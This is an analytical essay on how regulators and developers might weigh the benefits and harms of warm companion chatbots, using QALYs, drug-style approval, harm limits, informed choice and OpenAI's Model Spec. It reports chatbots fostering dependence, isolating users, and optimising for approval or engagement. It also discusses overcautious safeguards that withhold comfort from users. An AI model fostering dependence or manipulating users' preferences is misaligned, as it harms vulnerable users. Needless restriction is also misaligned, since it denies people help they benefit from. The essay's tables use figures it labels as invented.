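Even a company that knew exactly how its users fared would have to decide how much harm to accept. The decision is fairly easy for instructions on building a pathogen, because a developer can block them with little effect on honest users. It is harder for warmth, because the same reply can help one user and harm another. A nurse might tell a chatbot about a patient who died, at four in the morning when nobody she knows is awake. It replies that she did all she could and that it is always there to listen. She is able to sleep, and she has lunch with her sister the next day. A student who has stopped going to lectures might get the same reply and have one more reason not to phone anyone.

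Blocking the reply would deny the nurse a benefit, and allowing it may harm the student. A filter can't tell the two cases apart from the reply alone, and the developer may know little about either person. Engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system in use, including its users, not of any one component, as Fearnley and colleagues explain. Denton and colleagues call the long-term emotional effects of AI companions "deeply dualistic", because some users become less lonely while others grow dependent and suffer severe distress when separated from the chatbot. A developer has to choose how warm to make its chatbot, and some users would have been better off with a different choice. Health economists, drug regulators, safety engineers and defenders of individual liberty would make that choice differently.

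### Adding up life years

Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. Each state of health has a weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. Economists multiply the weight by the number of years a person spends in that state. To find a weight, they might ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain illness. If the answer is eight, the weight is 0.8. A treatment that raises a depressed person's weight from 0.7 to 0.8 for six months produces 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 QALYs.

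The expected net benefit of a chatbot is the sum of its gains and losses, each multiplied by the number of people likely to experience it. In this example, which covers one million users over a year, all the inputs are invented:

| Effect of the chatbot | Share of users | People | QALYs each | Total QALYs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Modest benefit | 20% | 200,000 | +0.02 | +4,000 |
| Serious harm | 0.15% | 1,500 | −0.3 | −450 |
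| Mild harm | 5% | 50,000 | −0.05 | −2,500 |
| Net effect | | | | +1,050 |

A gain of 0.02 QALYs equals about a week of full health, and a loss of 0.3 equals nearly four months. One person can appear in two rows, for instance if the chatbot comforts her and also makes her dependent.

The chatbot does more good than harm on these figures. But if each person who benefits gains only 0.01 QALYs, the total benefit falls to 2,000 and the result is a net loss of 950. An economist can find out which inputs matter most by changing one at a time until the net effect reaches zero:

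| Input | Assumed value | Value at which the net effect is zero |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of users who benefit | 20% | 14.75% |
| Gain for each of them | 0.02 | 0.01475 |
| Share who suffer mild harm | 5% | 7.1% |
| Loss for each of them | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| Share who suffer serious harm | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Loss for each of them | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The net gain would disappear if the benefit shrank by about a quarter, whereas serious harm would have to become more than three times as common to have the same effect. In this example, whether the net effect is positive depends mainly on ordinary comfort and mild harm, and less on the severe cases that attract most attention. Different inputs could change that, but the result is a reason to study ordinary users too.

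The result depends on how long the comfort lasts and how much of the harm the chatbot causes, and both are unknown. A gain of 0.02 QALYs could come from an improvement of 0.04 in someone's quality-of-life weight for six months. If the improvement lasted only three months, the benefit would halve and the chatbot would do net harm. If it lasted the full six months, but half of the people in the mild harm row would have become just as lonely without the chatbot, the loss in that row would fall to 1,250 and the net gain would rise to 2,300. Existing trials can't supply these numbers for general chatbots. Most of the trials that found benefits tested purpose-built tools and reported scores on symptom questionnaires, which economists can convert into QALYs only with further assumptions.

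The example also leaves out deaths. If each death meant a loss of 40 QALYs, 27 additional deaths among the million users would turn the net gain into a loss. In the version with the smaller benefit, preventing 24 deaths would turn the loss into a gain. At the worldwide rate, about 90 of the million would die by suicide in a year, so either change would be large. But even a 10% change, or nine deaths, would shift the total by 360 QALYs.

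Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) can be used to compare a person who sleeps a little better with one who falls ill, and they count people who would otherwise get no help. However, QALYs measure health, and much of what worries people about chatbots isn't illness. EQ-5D, a questionnaire often used to work out the quality weights, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. It has no question about friendship or independent judgement, so someone who drifted away from her friends without becoming anxious or depressed might show no loss. Disability campaigners object more generally that QALYs give a year of life less value if the person has a lasting disability.

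### The rule for medicines

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must provide substantial evidence that it works, usually from randomised trials. The Food and Drug Administration must also conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use in particular patients. Regulators judge this by considering how serious the illness is and what other treatments exist, rather than by applying a fixed formula.

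Regulators can therefore approve a drug despite a serious side effect. Clozapine can cause a fatal shortage of white blood cells, but it helps some people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. American regulators approved it in 1989 for severely ill patients in this group and required regular blood tests. A chatbot might similarly be worth its risks for isolated people with mild depression but not for people with a history of mania.

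This approach puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the data and the profits. Few chatbots would currently meet it. SmarterArticles discusses a widely quoted figure that only 16% of chatbot interventions based on large language models have been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy.

A general chatbot fits the medicines rule badly, though. A regulator can approve a drug for schizophrenia, but ChatGPT has no single use, and the same person may ask it about a tax form and later about her marriage. No one prescribes it, either. Chatbots also change quickly. OpenAI substantially updated GPT-5 two months after its release, so a six-month trial of the original would have ended long after most people had stopped using that version. A regulator could approve a company's testing process instead of each model, but would then have less direct evidence about the product on sale.

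Waiting for evidence can do harm or prevent it, depending on what the evidence would show. In the invented example, delaying the chatbot by a year would forgo 1,050 QALYs per million users if the first set of inputs were right, and save 950 if the second were. Regulators may be too cautious in such cases, because the public can more easily identify patients injured by an approved drug than patients who went without a useful one.

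### A fixed limit on severe harm

Fearnley and colleagues write that safety engineers try to reduce risk to an "acceptable level". For chatbots, this could mean setting a maximum rate of severe harm that no benefit can justify exceeding. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a one in 10,000 chance of death a year as a rough upper limit for members of the public living near industrial hazards. Companies whose risks fall below that limit must still reduce them until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

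A limit on the rate of harm protects people whose harm might otherwise be outweighed by benefits to others. Without a limit, a company could justify a psychotic episode in one user by arguing that its product slightly relieved boredom in thousands of others. A limit is also relatively easy to enforce, because an inspector has to estimate only one rate and doesn't have to agree with the company about the value of companionship.

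The invented chatbot seriously harms 15 users per 10,000. A regulator with a limit of 10 would ban it, despite its net benefit. But a redesign that cut the figure to 9 would meet the limit without helping the 50,000 people with mild harm, who together lose more than five times as much as the seriously harmed. If dependence mostly means lost sleep and neglected friends, a limit on severe harm will miss most of it.

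A limit can also forbid something that prevents more cases of severe harm than it causes. Imagine a chatbot that brings on 1,200 serious episodes of illness among a million users and prevents 3,000 others. Counting only the 1,200 would put it over the limit. The regulator could subtract the prevented episodes, but would then be trading one group's health against another's, which the limit was meant to rule out. The choice of limit also depends partly on benefits, since people accept risks from surgery that they would never accept from a toy.

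### Informed choice

Under an informed-choice approach, a company should tell people how its chatbot may affect them and let them decide whether to use it. The state already mostly lets adults climb mountains, drink alcohol and stay in unhappy marriages. The nurse knows better than any regulator how much a conversation at four in the morning is worth to her. Informed choice also accommodates people who value things that QALYs leave out, such as privacy or a relationship that others find strange.

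The choice counts only if the person has relevant information, a reasonable alternative, and the ability to change their mind. Terms of service that nobody reads don't provide that information. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish their test results for ten models in an "AI Nutrition Label", which links each summary score to the measures and transcripts behind it. Such a label could help someone choose between chatbots. But the scores come from simulated conversations, so the label can't give the odds that a particular user will become dependent, and no company could honestly state those odds today.

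The bigger problem is that users may be unable to change their minds. A person in the early stages of mania may feel unusually clear-headed and reject every warning. Emotional dependence by definition involves some loss of control, so consent given in January may not reflect what the user wants in June. Companies could ask for consent again at intervals, preferably when the user isn't in the middle of an emotional conversation. That wouldn't address harm to other people, such as a child whose father spends every evening with a chatbot.

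Minors have less experience managing these risks, and most countries already restrict what they can buy or agree to. OpenAI has published separate principles for teenagers, reproduced in techyes' *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*, which put their safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". Under these principles, the chatbot should encourage offline relationships, be clear about what to expect, and treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults. A cut-off at 18 is crude, since it gives a stable 17-year-old more protection than a 30-year-old who has just left hospital after a psychotic episode. But it is easier to apply, and much less intrusive, than having a company estimate each adult's mental state.

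### Comparing one design with another

People often argue about whether chatbots are better than no chatbots. But a developer rarely faces that choice, and a chatbot that beats nothing may still be worse than another version the developer could have released. Suppose the chatbot in the example has a plainer sibling that is slightly less comforting and less likely to foster dependence. Again, the figures are invented:

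| Design | Benefit | Serious harm | Mild harm | Net QALYs per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Warm | 20% gain 0.02 | 0.15% lose 0.3 | 5% lose 0.05 | +1,050 |
| Plain | 18% gain 0.02 | 0.05% lose 0.3 | 2% lose 0.05 | +2,450 |

The warm design does better than no chatbot, but releasing it instead of the plain one would result in 1,400 fewer QALYs. This loss doesn't show up if the warm design is compared only with no chatbot.

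There is some evidence that designs differ more in their harms than in their benefits. In simulated conversations run by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the best and worst models differed by 38.6 percentage points in avoiding undesirable behaviour, but by only 15.9 points in showing desirable behaviour. If real users respond the same way, some developers could remove a lot of harm while losing little of the benefit. The trial in which warmer chatbots increased attachment without improving mental health is consistent with this.

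Medical advice is another example. SmarterArticles describes a study by Rachel Draelos and colleagues, published in February 2026, in which 16 doctors marked 888 answers from four chatbots to the same 222 questions. The doctors judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.5% of GPT-4o's. Whatever the benefit of using a chatbot, a patient was more than twice as likely to get an unsafe answer from GPT-4o as from Claude. However, the questions were about physical illness, and the models are no longer current.

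Improvements to one product can matter as much as differences between products. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. If all the harm in the first example also fell by 65%, the version with the halved benefit would change from a net loss of 950 QALYs to a net gain of about 970. However, injuries may not fall in proportion to unsatisfactory replies.

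The comparison also has to include what users would do next. People who find the plain design too cold may go back to their friends or switch to a companion app with fewer safeguards. A developer that ignores those who switch will overestimate the benefit of its restraint.

### Who gains and who loses

In the first example, 200,000 people each gain about a week and 1,500 each lose nearly four months. Many people would object to this exchange even though the total is positive, because the gains don't compensate the people who lose. One response is to give more weight to large losses, though how much more is a moral judgement. If a QALY lost through serious harm counts four times as much as any other, the net effect becomes 4,000 − 2,500 − 1,800, which is a loss of 300. The gains and losses balance at a weight of about 3.3.

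It also matters who the 1,500 are. If the chatbot mostly harms people who are already lonely or prone to psychosis, while people with good friends and stable health get most of the comfort, it widens an existing inequality. The research that Denton and colleagues cite gives some reason to worry about this, because companions improved long-term wellbeing for people who already had moderate social networks. But in the Mexican trial, the app reduced severe depression, so the women with the most to gain seem to have benefited too. Developers should report separate results for vulnerable groups as well as the average.

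Some losses fall on people other than the user. Denton and colleagues suggest that if many people get used to conversations that demand nothing in return, norms of reciprocity could weaken throughout a community. They also cite speculation that people who get answers from AI will contribute less to shared knowledge, which could eventually affect people who never use a chatbot. These effects are much more speculative than a user's own anxiety, and it would be hard to attribute them to one product. An analyst can leave them out if she says so, but the omission shouldn't be taken as evidence that they are zero.

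### When the chatbot changes what people want

All of these methods rely to some extent on what people say they value. Economists derive health weights from people's judgements, and companies rely on ratings and continued use. Dependence on AI can change those judgements, which makes the measured benefit unreliable in the cases that cause most concern.

Whether a change in someone's life counts as a harm or a benefit can depend on whether researchers use the person's standards from before or after it. For example, in January a woman rates her life at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. She says she would rate a life in which she spent every evening with a chatbot and seldom saw her friends at 0.7. By December she is living that life and rates it at 0.9. Her life is 0.1 worse by her January standards, but her December rating is 0.1 higher than the one she gave in January. Both calculations describe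 the same change in her circumstances, so the researcher has to decide whether to use her January or December rating of the new life.

Philosophers call this problem "adaptive preferences". Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to argue that satisfying a preference may have little value if the preference arose only because the alternatives were out of reach. Amartya Sen made a related point about people in lasting poverty, who may learn to want little and report being content. A lonely man who stops hoping for friends after a year with a chatbot could likewise be happier because he has learned to want less.

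But people's preferences also change for the better. Someone who dreads having children may love being a parent, and someone who joins a choir reluctantly may come to love it. It would be silly to hold either of them to their earlier opinion. The woman might likewise have discovered that she never much enjoyed her friends' company. So we can't discount her new preferences just because a chatbot changed them.

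How much respect her December judgement deserves depends partly on how the change came about. It deserves respect if she compared her evenings and concluded that she preferred the chatbot. It deserves less if the chatbot told her that her friends were using her, or if she tried to cut down and couldn't. Denton and colleagues describe a more gradual route, in which an AI that rarely gets angry or disappointed lowers a user's tolerance for people who do. She may then sincerely find her friends tiring without seeing why.

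Researchers can use measures that don't depend on whether people like the product, such as sleep, attendance at work and failed attempts to cut down. They can also ask people about the product after a break from it. In Hunt Allcott's experiment, participants who had stayed off Facebook for four weeks used it less afterwards, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit. But the break itself may affect people's answers, because it may restore an old perspective or just make them miserable, as the withdrawal of GPT-4o did for some users.

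Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun as saying that the real alignment problem is that "humans want self-destructive things" and companies have an incentive to supply them. This is too sweeping to guide policy. A more defensible rule would be to presume that adults know what is good for them unless there is specific evidence to the contrary, such as loss of control.

### The cost of stricter safeguards

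A safeguard can reduce harm and still leave users worse off overall. In the first example, suppose a developer makes its chatbot more reserved with everyone. Serious harm falls by half, which saves 225 QALYs, and mild harm falls by a tenth, which saves another 250. If the colder replies also reduce the benefit by 15%, the million users lose 600 QALYs, for a net loss of 125. Someone who gives extra weight to serious harm might still choose the safeguard, but they should know about the net loss.

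Applying a safeguard only to people who show signs of trouble would preserve more of the benefit. But the company would have to monitor intimate conversations, and it would still sometimes apply the safeguard by mistake to people like the grieving widow.

Tests can make developers either too cautious or not cautious enough. If a test only penalises bad replies, a chatbot can do well by being evasive. OpenAI designed MentalHealthBench to assess helpfulness as well as safety, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues similarly score desirable and undesirable behaviour separately. In their simulated conversations, models showed the desirable behaviours in only 68.7% of evaluations.

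### A scoring method for regulators

A few organisations have published rules for making these trade-offs. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, offers regulators a list of harms and benefits for deciding which uses of AI have the greatest consequences for society. The psychological harms include addiction that damages relationships or life satisfaction, while the benefits include companionship for people who have no human contact available and the freedom to speak without feeling judged. Regulators score each category from 1 to 5 and decide how much weight to give it.

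Comparing harms and benefits side by side is sensible, but the result can depend on how they are weighted. If a regulator scores a companion app 4 out of 5 for psychological harm and 3 out of 5 for psychological benefit, the harm is greater when both have equal weight. If she doubles the weight of the benefit, the benefit is greater, by 6 to 4. A five-point scale also offers no obvious way to compare a mild harm affecting 50,000 people with a severe harm affecting 1,500.

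A more basic flaw in SCSP's scoring instructions is that an app can get the best scores for both psychological harm and psychological benefit without anyone having checked how its users are doing. It gets the lowest harm score if its developer addressed unwanted uses during design, whether or not the precautions worked. It can get the highest benefit score just by giving sufficient warnings of its dangers.

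### OpenAI's rules on wellbeing and autonomy

OpenAI makes many of its trade-offs in its *Model Spec* (2025), whose principles include both maximising users' freedom and minimising harm. When these conflict, the outcome depends largely on how much authority OpenAI has given each rule. Nobody outside the company can override a "root" rule, but a model can set aside a "guideline" if the context suggests that the user wants something else. OpenAI prefers guidelines where it can use them, partly to avoid paternalism. Rules at an intermediate "system" level can vary with the user's age.

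These levels roughly match two of the approaches above. A root rule works like a fixed limit, and a guideline leaves the decision to the user. In October 2025 Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, announced a new root-level section on keeping people connected to the wider world and avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. An adult could therefore ask ChatGPT to swear, but not to encourage dependence. The new section limits the model's conduct, not the number of people harmed, so OpenAI could comply perfectly and still have many dependent users.

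A reader's comment on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes a broader instruction, which tells Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to be "especially careful" not to let users develop emotional attachment to it. The reader objects that the instruction is particularly bad for people who have no other relationships. It covers attachment as well as dependence, so it could rule out harmless fondness along with the damaging kind.

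OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that models should aim to benefit users, not to increase revenue or the time users spend in the product without benefiting from it. The principle is sound, but OpenAI still needs a way to determine which time is beneficial, and users whose preferences have been altered can't reliably report this.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the rules around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes faithfulness, the foundational value, as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and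 act for themselves. A chatbot that left a user less able to manage alone would fail by that standard, even if the user rated it highly in a satisfaction survey.

OpenAI's new Model Spec also addresses the conflict between pleasing people and overruling them. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI instead wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

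This is a reasonable way to treat the angry email, because the user will probably have calmed down by morning. It works less well for preferences that have changed over a year. A woman who has gradually lost interest in her friends could think carefully, with all the relevant facts, and still choose the chatbot. The model could tell her what she seems to have given up, but if she repeated her choice, the model would have to either respect it or decide that her judgement was no longer her own.

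Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar in practice to the old one. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed an instruction to love humanity when it cut detailed style guidance. Newsroom America reports that under the new rules, the model should adapt its style to what people prefer but should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks they want to hear it. A user who likes a warm chatbot may therefore get an even warmer one, even if the chatbot created that preference. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and the five values have no weights for when they conflict.
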